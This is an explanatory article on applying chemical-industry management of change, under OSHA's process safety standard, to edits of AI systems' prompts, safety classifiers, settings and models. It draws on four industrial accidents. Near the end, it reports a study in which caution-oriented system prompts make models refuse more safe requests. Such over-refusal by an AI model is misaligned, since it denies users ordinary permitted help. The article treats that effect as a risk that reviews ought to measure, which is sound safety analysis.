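# Management of Change for AI Systems: Reviewing System Prompts, Safety Classifiers and Model Updates

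## What management of change requires, and the parts of an AI system it can cover

Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure for reviewing and authorising a modification before anyone makes it. It comes from the chemical and oil industries, where a new length of pipe or a different alarm setting can make a safe plant dangerous. In the United States it is a legal duty at many such plants. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) included it in its process safety management (PSM) standard in 1992. The requirement is in paragraph (l) of the standard (Code of Federal Regulations, title 29, section 1910.119).

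Companies that run AI chatbots also modify working systems. A few words of new instructions, a looser filter or a retrained model can each change what a chatbot will help someone do. An operator can use the industrial procedure to track these changes, but paragraph (l) of the OSHA standard does not require it to, because the standard covers listed chemicals and large quantities of flammable gases and liquids.

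### Which changes the rule covers

The standard's current text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations), bases coverage on the quantity of a chemical present. An employer is covered if it has, for example, 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 100 pounds of phosgene in a process, or 10,000 pounds of certain flammable gases or liquids in one place, with some exceptions for fuel and storage tanks. The standard does not cover retail facilities or oil and gas drilling.

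Under paragraph (l)(1), an employer with a covered process must "establish and implement" written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. An auditor therefore has to check both that the written procedures exist and that people follow them.

OSHA explained why it requires management of change in the preamble to its final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). Many of the incidents it had reviewed followed a change to the process, and it gave the explosion at Flixborough in England as its example. Hardly anyone disputed the principle, but commenters argued over what the rule should cover, and two of the answers matter for applying it to software.

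Air Products and Chemicals, an industrial gas company, objected that the draft covered only physical changes. It argued that a proposal to alter an operating procedure deserved the same scrutiny as a change in the piping. OSHA thought other parts of the draft already achieved this, but it added the word "procedures" to (l)(1) to remove the doubt. Amoco and the American Iron and Steel Institute wanted a narrower rule. The Institute pointed out that a steel mill's building may be very large, and that people alter it in many ways that have no bearing on the process inside. OSHA accepted that too, which is why the rule covers only those facility changes that "affect a covered process". So neither the size of a change nor its physical form determines whether it needs review, and even a rewritten paragraph of instructions can require it.

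Appendix C to the standard, which is non-binding guidance, includes computer program revisions and changes to alarms and interlocks (devices that automatically prevent unsafe actions) in its list of equipment changes. It also distinguishes operating a plant from changing it. Operators may freely adjust temperatures, pressures and flows within established limits, but any operation outside those limits needs review and approval first. A plant that put a language model in control of part of a covered process would presumably have to review changes to the model too, but only because the process involves hazardous chemicals.

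### Replacement in kind

Plants replace worn parts every day, and a full review of every replacement would be impractical. Paragraph (l)(1) of the standard therefore exempts "replacement in kind", which paragraph (b) defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification".

OSHA's draft did not define "replacement in kind." Johnson Wax complained that the agency had put the term in quotation marks without explaining it, and Exxon supplied the definition that OSHA adopted almost unchanged. Exxon was particularly worried that "in kind" might be misread as requiring the same brand and model number.

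For example, the design specification for a control valve on a reactor's feed line might give its size, material and pressure rating, and require it to close by itself if it loses its air supply, so that a failure stops the feed. If the valve wears out and a mechanic fits one from a different manufacturer that meets the same specification, that is a replacement in kind and needs no MOC review. A valve from the original manufacturer might fit the same flanges and work normally on an ordinary day, but open on loss of air. It does not meet the specification, so fitting it is a change, and someone has to review it first.

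The exemption is only as reliable as the specification it depends on. If the engineers had never written down which way the valve must fail, the mechanic could have fitted the wrong one and honestly called it a replacement in kind.

### What the employer must address beforehand

Paragraph (l)(2) lists five matters that the procedures must address before any change. For example, a plant might want to raise the upper temperature limit of a reactor from 150 °C to 165 °C because the chemists expect a better yield.

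The employer must address the technical basis for the change, which here means the laboratory data on yield and whatever the chemists know about the temperature at which the reaction starts to run away. The employer must also address the effect on safety and health. Pressure will be higher at 165 °C, so an engineer has to check that the relief valve can still vent the vessel fast enough. Operating procedures will need to change because the old instructions tell operators to start cooling at a temperature that is now normal. The employer must also address the necessary time period, which might be a two-week trial or a permanent new limit, and the authorisation requirements, meaning who has to approve the change before it goes ahead.

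Paragraph (l) does not prescribe a method for judging a change's effect on safety, specify the approver's job title or set a threshold for approval, so an employer could address all five matters carefully and still approve a bad change. OSHA deliberately wrote the standard this way. Organization Resources Counselors, the consulting group whose recommendations shaped the proposal, had quoted an earlier OSHA finding that detailed specification standards tend to "freeze technology". It urged rules about how companies manage hazards instead.

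Appendix C fills some of the gap. For a minor, well-understood change, a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough, as long as the people affected are told. For a complex or significant design change, the appendix suggests a formal hazard evaluation with approvals from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. It also recommends a time limit on every temporary change, because uncontrolled temporary changes tend to become permanent.

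### Informing people and updating the records

Paragraph (l)(3) requires the employer to inform and train everyone whose job the change affects. Several companies asked OSHA to limit this duty to process operators. OSHA refused, and expanded the wording to name maintenance and contract workers. It reasoned that a contractor who hasn't heard about a change may cause an accident by doing the job as usual.

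Paragraph (l)(2) requires the five matters to be addressed before *any change*, but training only has to be complete before *start-up* of the affected part of the process. OSHA's draft had required training before "implementation", but commenters persuaded the agency that a plant can sensibly install new equipment while training continues, as long as nobody runs it.

Paragraphs (l)(4) and (l)(5) require the employer to update the process safety information and the operating procedures and practices if a change makes them out of date. "Process safety information" is a defined body of records covering the hazards of the chemicals, the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, the consequences of going outside those limits, and the design of the equipment, including relief systems and interlocks. Every later hazard analysis starts from these records, and so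 does any later claim that a part is a replacement in kind. Paragraph (l) does not specify how long the employer must keep the review paperwork. Appendix C recommends keeping copies of process changes where operators and hazard-analysis teams can find them.

### The pre-startup safety review

A separate check comes between the approval and the moment the plant runs. Paragraph (i) requires a pre-startup safety review for new facilities, and for modified ones when the modification is significant enough to require a change in the process safety information. Before any highly hazardous chemical enters the process, the review must confirm that:

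- the construction and equipment match the design specifications;
- the safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate;
- a modified facility has met the requirements of paragraph (l), or, for a new facility, a team has carried out a hazard analysis and the employer has resolved or implemented its recommendations;
- every employee involved in operating the process has completed training.

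The management-of-change review examines a proposal, while the pre-startup review examines what the builders actually installed, which may differ from the proposal. In the reactor example, the approved plan may call for a larger relief valve, but someone still has to inspect the vessel to confirm that the larger valve is there.

OSHA added the word "significant" after commenters objected that minor modifications should not need this second check. The agency replied that it had never intended to cover slight modifications, and it kept its test of whether a modification requires a change to the written safety information. The test is easy to apply, but a plant with thin records will seldom need to change them and so will seldom trigger the check.

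### Whether the text has changed since 1992

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule to protect the public and the environment. Its management of change provision, 40 CFR 68.75, uses nearly the same words as OSHA's.

OSHA had not amended paragraphs (l) and (i) in 2025 or 2026 as of 13 August 2026, the date of the current eCFR text. This is consistent with OSHA's list of *Federal Register* notices on the standard as it stood in April 2026, which has no entries for 2026 and only one for 2025, an extension of approval for the standard's paperwork requirements. The list also records that OSHA briefly suspended paragraph (l) in June 1992 and lifted the suspension that August. Compared with the wording OSHA quoted in its 1992 preamble, (l)(1) now has an added plural "s" and (l)(3) is missing a "the".

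EPA's rules are less settled. In February 2026 the agency proposed to revise its chemical accident rules. The summary of EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists third-party audits, hot-work permits and process safety information among the provisions that would change, but not management of change or the pre-startup review. The proposal could still affect both indirectly, because a change in the process safety information triggers EPA's pre-startup review, as it does OSHA's. EPA expected to publish a final rule late in the year, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a law-firm note from January 2026.

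### What a deployed AI system consists of

A chatbot has several parts, and different teams, sometimes different companies, maintain them, though users see a single product. For example, a parent might ask the assistant on a pharmacy chain's website how much liquid paracetamol a two-year-old can have. The website's code puts the chain's standing instructions in front of the message and may add a page from the medicine's leaflet. A small separate model checks the message for signs of danger. The main model writes an answer, a second check runs on that answer, and the website displays it.

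The main model consists of numbers, usually billions of them, that the developer sets during training. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. In an ordinary chatbot, the numbers don't change while people chat.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. The result can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then makes it a better one. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Much of a chatbot's tone and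 much of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests come from post-training. Both depend on the same numbers, so retraining a model to sound warmer may also change which requests it refuses.

A model update is any replacement or retraining of the model behind a product, whether or not its name changes. After an update, the pharmacy's assistant could start giving parents different advice without any sign of the change on the website.

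The standing instructions are the system prompt, which is text that the operator gives the model before the user's first message. The pharmacy's might tell the model to answer from the leaflet and to send any question about a child under three to a pharmacist. Anyone with the right access can edit it in minutes, without retraining the model. But a system prompt is written in ordinary language and the model's response to it is probabilistic, so an edit can have effects that its writer never considered. An added line asking for short answers might lead the model to drop the sentence about not giving two paracetamol products at once. In the OSHA rule's terms, a system prompt is more like an operating procedure than a piece of equipment, so the closest match in (l)(1) is the word "procedures", which Air Products got added.

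A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and can block, reroute or flag them. Typically it gives each message a score, and the operator chooses the score at which it acts. With the threshold at 0.5, a message that scores 0.6 is blocked. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.7, perhaps because customers have complained about harmless questions being refused, the same message goes through. An engineer can also retrain the classifier, apply it only to questions and not to answers, or have it flag messages for later reading instead of blocking them. The operator also has to choose whether messages wait or go through unscreened when the classifier crashes or responds too slowly.

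Settings are the numerical and on-off choices that govern how the model runs, such as the maximum length of an answer. One of the commonest is temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, the probability of picking it at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

When a model has only two candidate tokens, scoring 2 and 0, it picks the lower-scoring one about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, 27% at 2, and less than 2% at 0.5. If that token begins a wrong dose, changing one digit in a settings file to raise the temperature from 1 to 2 more than doubles how often parents see the wrong dose.

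The surrounding code does everything else. It assembles the text that the model receives, fetches documents, stores notes from earlier conversations and connects the model to tools such as web search or an ordering system. Edits to this code can affect safety even when they seem unrelated to it. For example, if a programmer saves money by trimming the oldest text from long conversations, the system prompt may be removed. Giving a chatbot permission to place orders also means it can do harm through its actions as well as through bad advice.

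Management of change should cover the whole deployed configuration, which is the exact combination of model, system prompt, classifiers, settings and surrounding code, because that is what users interact with. The parts also depend on one another. For example, a classifier that worked well on the old model's answers may miss the same content when a new model phrases it differently, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

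### Where the comparison is loose

OSHA wrote its standard to protect employees, whereas a chatbot operator has to think mostly about users and anyone those users might harm. OSHA also lists the chemicals and quantities its rule covers, so an employer can look up whether the rule applies. An AI operator who adopts the procedure voluntarily has to decide which products are hazardous enough to need it.

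The biggest difference is in the specification. Engineers can say in a few lines what a valve must do, but nobody can write down everything a language model should say, and the model may answer the same question differently on different days. An AI specification will therefore consist largely of pass rates on a set of tests, for instance that the assistant refers the user to a pharmacist for at least 99 of 100 questions about small children. This is usable, but it covers only what somebody thought to test.

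The table lists each requirement with its nearest counterpart for AI systems. The requirements in the left-hand column are law for covered chemical processes. The right-hand column is inference that OSHA has not endorsed. In that column, a regression test compares the new version with the old one to find behaviour that has become worse, and a rollback returns the system to the last approved configuration.

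| OSHA requirement | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Covered process, (a): listed chemicals, or certain flammable gases and liquids, at or above set quantities | A product that the operator has decided could cause serious harm if it changed for the worse |
| Written procedures for managing changes, (l)(1) | A written procedure covering model updates, system prompts, safety classifiers, settings and surrounding code |
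| Exemption for replacement in kind, (b) and (l)(1) | A replacement that satisfies a written specification, such as moving the identical configuration to another server of the same type |
| Technical basis, (l)(2)(i) | The purpose of the edit, and the evidence that it will achieve it |
| Impact on safety and health, (l)(2)(ii) | Regression tests on the whole deployed configuration, plus a judgement about harms that the tests do not cover |
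| Modifications to operating procedures, (l)(2)(iii) | New instructions for on-call engineers, content reviewers and customer support |
| Necessary time period, (l)(2)(iv) | A start date and, for a temporary change, an expiry date |
| Authorisation requirements, (l)(2)(v) | A named approver for each kind of edit |
| Informing and training affected workers before start-up, (l)(3) | Briefing engineers, reviewers, support staff and contractors before users receive the change |
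| Updating process safety information, (l)(4) | Updating the record of the deployed configuration, its known hazards and its test results |
| Updating operating procedures and practices, (l)(5) | Updating the instructions for monitoring, incidents and rollback |
| Pre-startup safety review, (i) | A last check that the configuration about to go live is the approved one, that monitoring and rollback work, and that staff are ready |

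## How unreviewed changes caused industrial accidents

Every safeguard in a chemical plant depends on assumptions about the rest of the plant. A relief valve protects a vessel only if the vessel can withstand the pressure at which the valve opens. Changing one part of the plant can therefore disable a safeguard elsewhere. The plant may still run normally for weeks, because the fault has no effect until conditions drift to the point where the safeguard should act.

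Official investigators found this sequence in four accidents between 1974 and 2008. The changes were a replacement pipe, two improvised ways of emptying a vessel, and a new control system.

### Flixborough, 1974

Nypro's factory at Flixborough in England made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. In one section, gravity moved cyclohexane, a liquid comparable to petrol, through six reactors in a row, each 14 inches lower than the one before. The reactors ran at 155 °C and a pressure of 8.8 kilograms per square centimetre (1 kg/cm² is roughly atmospheric pressure).

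On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from reactor 5, and the next morning a manager found a crack about six feet long in its shell. Managers and engineers met that morning and decided to take reactor 5 out, run a pipe from reactor 4 to reactor 6, and restart with five reactors.

A government-appointed Court of Inquiry took evidence from everyone it listed as attending that meeting. The Court reported in *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975) that nobody there seemed to regard the connection as more than "a routine plumbing job". Only the area engineer was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why reactor 5 had cracked. That worry, and the awkward job of lifting the reactor out, distracted him from the pipe.

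The openings on the reactors were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that a straight pipe of that size could carry the flow and withstand the working pressure, but they hadn't yet realised that the two openings were at different heights. To connect them, the fitters had to weld three lengths into a dog-leg and bolt it between two bellows (flexible joints that let hot pipework expand). The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which stated clearly that two bellows must not be out of line in the same pipe unless the pipe has adequate support.

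The shape mattered because of how pressure acts on bellows. It pushes on each one with a thrust *PA*, the pressure times the cross-sectional area, which at Flixborough came to about 38 tonnes. In a straight pipe the two thrusts are in line and cancel out. In a dog-leg they are offset by a distance 2*e*, so they try to turn the pipe, and the bellows have to resist with a sideways force *F* at each end. If the centres of the bellows are 2*L* apart, the turning effects balance when 2*L* × *F* = 2*e* × *PA*, so

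*F* = *PA* × *e* / *L*.

For a straight pipe, *e* is zero and so is the sideways force. At Flixborough the sideways force was about 2.8 tonnes, on joints that should carry none. The staff's calculation may well have been right for a straight pipe, but the pipe they fitted was not straight.

The plant's safety valves opened at 11 kg/cm². With the original equipment, operators could let the pressure rise somewhat above 8.8 kg/cm² during start-up and vent the excess, and at least one technician regularly let it reach 9.1 or 9.2. The Court saw no danger in this, because the safety valves would have released any serious excess. The new pipe removed that protection, although nobody had changed the valves or the operating instructions. When investigators built a replica on the site, its bellows distorted permanently at 9.8 kg/cm². The replica's bellows were less stiff than average, but calculations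 described in The Chemical Engineer (2024) also put the likely failure point, at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, below the safety valves' setting of about 10.8 bar.

Before restarting, the staff filled the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm² to look for leaks, but nobody tested the pipe's strength. The Health and Safety Executive's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* lists a lack of pressure testing among the failings. The British Standard called for a test that would have gone above 11 kg/cm². The Court concluded that such a test would "almost certainly" have broken the assembly and averted the disaster.

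Nypro had nobody on site who could be relied on to spot the problem. Its works engineer had left early in the year, and the man coordinating the engineering department in his place had an electrical qualification. The general works manager and the managing director were both chemical engineers. Nobody asked a senior engineer at a related company, who was available by telephone. He told the Court he would have insisted on finding the cause of the crack before any restart. The area engineer sketched a proper support for the pipe, but nobody built it and he didn't press for it, so the pipe rested on scaffold poles meant only to hold it during assembly.

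Production resumed early on 1 April. The pipe held for two months, although one witness saw it lift slightly off its supports under pressure. On 1 June, during a start-up after repairs elsewhere, it broke. The escaping cyclohexane formed a vapour cloud and exploded, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. The Court did not blame the operators. Pressure and temperature had probably been higher than at any time since the pipe was installed, but no higher than careful operators could be expected to allow.

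Engineers continued to disagree about what broke the pipe. In Process Engineering's *FLIXBOROUGH 25 years on*, the proponent of a rival "water theory" questioned the Court's explanation of the bellows failure but agreed that the offset bellows made the assembly weak. The case for reviewing the pipe holds whichever explanation of the trigger is right.

The Court recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standard as the original plant. It also wanted a competent person to inspect any hazardous pressure system after a significant modification and before it went back into use, similar to the pre-startup safety review that OSHA later required. Mundy (2024) noted in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* that the idea now called management of change was not widely appreciated among engineers in 1974. The Court thought such a combination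 of errors was very unlikely to happen again.

### Anacortes and Baltimore, 1998

In the next two accidents, the staff had changed how they worked but not the equipment. Both happened after OSHA's rule took effect.

At the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a delayed coking unit turned heavy, tar-like oil into petrol and fuel oil, and left solid coke in drums several storeys high. Operators normally cooled a full drum with steam and then water before opening it and cutting the coke out. On 24 November 1998 a storm cut off the electricity and steam when one drum had been filling for only about an hour and was 7% full. Oil solidified in the inlet pipe before the steam came back, so the operators couldn't inject steam by the usual route.

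The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not enforce regulations, described what followed in a 2001 bulletin, *Management of Change*. According to the bulletin, the refinery had faced a partly filled drum before, in 1996. Staff added water to cool the contents, and when they opened the drum, a torrent of water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended a written procedure for partly filled drums, but nobody completed it.

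The supervisor in 1998 remembered the earlier incident and told the night shift not to add water. The next morning he met the operators to decide how to empty the drum, with no engineer present. The bottom flange felt cool, and the sensors on the outside of the drum showed about 230 °F, compared with 800 °F for a typical full drum. The group concluded that the drum would be safe to open after some steaming. They kept as few people nearby as possible and gave breathing apparatus to the workers removing the bolts, so they clearly expected some danger, but they misjudged what it was.

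Only the material against the drum's walls had cooled. The oil inside was still hot enough to break down into vapour under pressure. A heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool by itself. When an operator lowered the bottom cover about 37 hours after the power failed, the vapour escaped and caught fire. The fire killed the supervisor, an operator and four contract workers. By then, the refinery had gone without the recommended procedure for two years.

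Six weeks earlier, staff at the CONDEA Vista detergent-ingredients plant in Baltimore had also improvised a way of clearing a vessel. About three months before that, the plant had replaced the aluminium chloride catalyst it added to its reactor with powdered aluminium, which formed the chloride inside. The new powder was denser, and some of it settled to the bottom, where sludge blocked the outlet.

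This time the people in charge asked for expert help. A chemist tested a sample of the sludge with water and found that it gave off heat and an acidic gas. He and an engineer nevertheless recommended adding eight parts of water to one of sludge as fast as possible, so that the extra water would absorb the heat. In the laboratory the gas had escaped freely, but the reactor was much more enclosed and held far more material. The temperature sensor was in a stagnant pipe and wasn't measuring the temperature of the reactor. After the water went in, its reading rose by 5 to 10 °C and levelled off, and the chemist and the engineer went home.

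That evening, the shift supervisor and the process supervisor agreed by telephone to inject a short burst of steam. The shift supervisor left a one-line note telling the night shift to clear the blockage with steam, but it didn't say for how long, and the night shift took this to mean continuous steam. The reactor exploded within minutes. Nobody died, but four people were hurt and the damage was about $13 million. The experts had considered water, but nobody made a comparable check of the steam.

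The Chemical Safety Board judged that a more analytical approach could have prevented both accidents, and it pointed out that neither was an emergency and the staff had time to investigate the problem. Unlike the Board's full investigation reports, its bulletins do not examine every cause of an accident. They are good evidence of what happened but weaker evidence that a missing review was the main cause.

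### Bayer CropScience, 2008

Ten years later, Bayer had a management of change programme and used it on one part of a project at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, but still had a fatal accident. The plant made methomyl, a highly toxic insecticide. During a shutdown in summer 2008, the company replaced a corroded pressure vessel called the residue treater and installed a new computer control system.

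The residue treater broke down leftover methomyl in hot solvent, in a reaction that gives off heat, so that the liquid could serve as boiler fuel. If methomyl enters a partly filled vessel at 135 °C, it breaks down about as fast as it arrives. In a cold vessel it accumulates, and it can all react at once when the liquid warms up. Automatic interlocks therefore kept the feed valve shut until the liquid was hot enough and circulating. The Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) explains how the plant came to run without these interlocks.

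Some operators routinely overrode the temperature interlock because the vessel's heater didn't quite bring the solvent to the required temperature. They opened the feed valve about five degrees early and let the reaction supply the remaining heat. During the August restart, the operators overrode the interlock again, but they had skipped filling the vessel with solvent and heating it. Programmers working on the new control system had also left the circulation interlock switched off.

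The new controls caused trouble further upstream. They showed some quantities in different units. Operators taped conversion sheets to the console, but some were still missing on the day of the accident. One operator told investigators that "we were pretty much guessing" at the solvent settings when they started the process. The solvent mixture was wrong, so the methomyl stayed dissolved and did not crystallize. When operators opened a centrifuge and found no crystals, they assumed the plant hadn't made any methomyl yet. Laboratory samples of the liquid leaving the centrifuge showed methomyl at up to eight times the normal limit, but the staff were busy with faulty equipment and did not review the results.

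At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator began feeding this liquid into the nearly empty residue treater. The liquid by then contained as much as 40% methomyl, compared with the usual 22%. Bayer had sized the treater's relief system for a methomyl concentration of no more than 1% in the vessel. The night shift didn't tell the day shift that the feed was running. A pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m., and the control room sent two workers to look for a blocked vent. The vessel exploded eight minutes later. One of the two died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Overriding the interlock had become a habit before the hazard began building up in the vessel that morning.

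Bayer had put the new vessel through its management of change programme, and the Board concluded that the replacement played no part in the accident. The company had also filled in pre-startup checklists, on which reviewers marked "yes" for whether adequate operating procedures existed for the modified plant. The operators were using an unsigned draft, watermarked November 2007, that didn't cover the new controls. The checklist for the control system also missed an uninstalled valve and a broken one. The reviewers answered "no" on whether enough technical staff would be on hand for the restart, and they named two people to deal with the problem but set no deadline.

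Training had been much better on a neighbouring unit, which made another insecticide, Larvin. When Bayer installed the same type of controls there, operators attended four formal sessions and practised on a simulator. Managers assumed this experience would carry over to methomyl, although operators found methomyl much harder to control.

A 2005 hazard analysis had also assumed that the interlocks would stay on at all times, and that operators would follow the written steps. The team covered 37 parts of the process in 12 meeting days of about six hours each, or just under two hours per part. It noticed that operators could alter the old control system's settings without authorisation but made no recommendation about this. The Board later recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses specifically examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing safeguards, as it noted in its review of the company's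 response (Chemical Safety Board, 2017). It is unclear whether the new system was any harder to override, because the Board wrote in one chapter that bypassing a safety interlock required a password the operators didn't have, and in another blamed a lack of password control.

### What went wrong repeatedly

In three of the four cases, the people involved did not recognise that they were making a change that needed review. The managers at Flixborough saw the work as a plumbing job. The Anacortes crew had no new equipment, only a drum in an unusual state. Some of the Bayer operators had overridden the interlock so often that doing so was routine. A rule requiring review of all significant changes is of little use to people who think nothing significant has changed. In its 2001 bulletin, the Chemical Safety Board advised companies to write down the normal limits for each task and train staff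 to recognise when they have gone outside them.

People who checked a change often checked the altered part in isolation. Nypro's staff assessed the pipe as if it were straight. Bayer's review was apparently correct about the new vessel but considered only the vessel. The Baltimore chemist tested the sludge in a laboratory rather than under the conditions in the reactor. An AI operator could make the same mistake by testing a new model without the system prompt and safety classifier that it will run with.

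A lack of competence can be hard to diagnose. Flixborough had no suitable mechanical engineer on site and the Anacortes meeting had no engineer at all, but at Baltimore a chemist and an engineer worked on the problem together and still recommended something dangerous. Qualified reviewers also need time. The Department of Employment report describes Flixborough's area engineer as reliable but overworked and recommends that senior managers know each person's workload. Many operators and other key staff at Bayer were working 60 to 70 hours a week before the restart, though the Board could not determine whether tiredness contributed to the accident.

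Temporary arrangements also stayed in place longer than they should have. The scaffold poles at Flixborough were adequate for the hours it took fitters to bolt up the pipe, but they stayed under it for two months of production. Bayer's operators kept using a workaround for a weak heater, and the 2005 hazard analysis team, apparently unaware of the problem, never recommended fixing the heater. At Baltimore, a steam injection was supposed to last a moment, but nobody stated when it should end.

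Companies sometimes did reviews, or the work those reviews called for, too late or not at all. Equilon didn't write its procedure in time for the next partly filled drum. A 2007 self-assessment at Bayer had called for revised operating procedures, but the revision and some other actions from the assessment were more than nine months overdue when the vessel exploded. A review finished after start-up can still find a hazard, but workers have already been exposed to it by then.

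None of the investigators concluded that anybody knowingly accepted the danger to save time. The Flixborough Court explicitly rejected that idea and thought the wish to resume production had led people to overlook the hazard. Bayer's managers had set no deadline, but the staff knew that stocks of methomyl were running low. So a procedure that starts only when somebody is worried would probably have failed in these cases, because people were either not worried or worried about something else.

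### How far accident evidence goes

In December 2000 the Chemical Safety Board (2000) announced that ineffective management of change had probably contributed to three serious accidents it had investigated, including the Anacortes fire. This count doesn't show what proportion of industrial accidents follow a badly managed change. To calculate a proportion, one would need to know how many accidents the Board had investigated over the same period and apply the same test for deficient management of change to each.

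Even a reliable share would be easy to misread. Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators examine 40 accidents that followed a change, and find that in 30 of them nobody had reviewed the change properly. That sounds damning, but what it means depends on how often companies skip the review when nothing goes wrong. Let *s* be the share of these accidents that followed an unreviewed change (here 0.75), and *u* the share of all changes that go unreviewed. The risk of an unreviewed change, relative to a reviewed one, is then

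*R* = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*u* / (1 − *u*)].

Suppose 75% of the accidents caused by changes involve unreviewed changes. If companies skip the review for 20% of all changes, an unreviewed change is 12 times as likely to cause an accident as a reviewed one. If they skip it for 75%, the risk is the same. If they skip it for 90%, unreviewed changes are only a third as risky, perhaps because companies save their reviews for the dangerous jobs. Accident investigators can estimate the share of accidents that involve unreviewed changes (*s*), but not the share of all changes that go unreviewed (*u*), because they don't investigate changes that cause no accident.

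Knowing *u* wouldn't settle the matter either. Companies that skip reviews may also neglect maintenance and training, which would account for some of the difference in risk. Investigators also find it much easier to see which question a reviewer should have asked once they know that a vessel exploded.

The accident reports describe some changes that did no harm at first. The Flixborough pipe ran for two months. Equilon's 1996 incident caused only a mess and a major clean-up. Bayer's operators had previously started the residue treater with the interlock overridden, and the vessel had survived. We know about these cases only because a disaster came later, and there must be many more that were never investigated. Experience can mislead the people running a plant, because they could reasonably have taken each of these cases as evidence that the shortcut was safe.

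Violation counts are similarly limited because they depend on what gets inspected. In 2005, three years before the explosion, Bayer's corporate auditors checked the methomyl and Larvin unit against 7 of the 14 parts of OSHA's standard, including management of change, and found 17 compliance problems. A tally of OSHA citations would likewise depend on which plants the inspectors visited. If they tend to go where something has already gone wrong, the tally will make deficient plants look more dangerous than they are on average.

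Accident investigations can establish how a particular change led to a particular failure, and sometimes which check would have caught it. The evidence that a check would have worked varies in strength. The Flixborough replica distorted at a pressure below the safety valves' setting, which supported the Court's conclusion that a strength test would almost certainly have exposed the weak pipe. The heat-transfer calculation for the Anacortes drum is almost as persuasive, since anyone could have done it beforehand. The Flixborough Court also believed that a slower, more thorough review, taking a few extra days, would have led the staff to notice at least some of the problems, but it said it could not be certain.

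## Deciding which edits need a review

A management-of-change procedure starts only when somebody recognises a change, and the people involved at Flixborough and Anacortes did not. AI operators face the same problem more often because their staff constantly edit prompts, code and settings, and most of the edits look trivial. Operators need a test for deciding which edits to review that does not depend on somebody being worried.

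### A replacement-in-kind test for AI

An engineer can often confirm that a replacement valve meets its design specification by reading the data sheet. A language model has no such data sheet, so an operator who wants to know whether an assistant sends worried parents to a pharmacist has to ask it many questions and read the answers. Those answers are evidence only about the configuration that produced them.

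For AI systems, an edit is therefore exempt only if the deployed configuration still meets a written behavioural specification and the evidence for that still applies. OSHA's definition doesn't mention evidence, so the second condition is an inference from how language models work. Old test results still apply if the model and its classifiers receive the same text and process it in the same way. Whoever wants the exemption should have to show this. Otherwise a colleague has to prove in advance that the edit is dangerous, which is much harder.

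For example, a hypothetical assistant answers the public's questions about medicines from the official leaflets. Its written specification requires it to give the dose in the leaflet, refer at least 99 of 100 questions about children under three to a pharmacist, and include any warning that matters for the question. The product's owner last tested it on 600 questions about doses and referrals. She had no test for missing warnings because answers were usually about 250 words long, which left room for them.

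Suppose customers complain that an assistant's answers are too long to read on a phone, so its owner adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to keep answers under 100 words. This edit needs a review because all her evidence that the assistant meets its specification comes from a configuration without that sentence. The assistant may still meet the specification, but nobody knows what the model will leave out to stay under the limit. If someone asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take for back pain, the model might keep the dose and drop the warning for people with stomach ulcers.

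### Whether small edits are harmless in practice

This test would be needlessly strict if small edits rarely affected safety. Several recent experiments provide evidence on this, though most used small open-weight models.

A new system prompt can make a model refuse more dangerous requests in two ways. It can help the model tell dangerous requests from safe ones, or it can simply make the model readier to refuse everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

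*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d*′ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower *c* means that it refuses more readily.

In one study, researchers wrote system prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing harmful requests, answering directly or asking for clarification. Each prompt had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a rule for doubtful cases. The researchers gave 13 models the same requests under each prompt. All 13 refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts, where the criterion *c* averaged 0.302, than under the "answer" prompts, where it averaged 0.553 (a lower *c* means a model refuses more readily). More explicit wording also made the models readier to refuse, but it had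 no reliable effect on sensitivity (*d*′), which stayed around 2.4.

For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, moving *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. Someone who tested only the unsafe requests would think the prompt had improved the model's judgement. The owner of the medication assistant could make this mistake by adding a line about caution and counting only the dangerous answers it prevents. The same line may also stop the assistant from telling people an ordinary dose.

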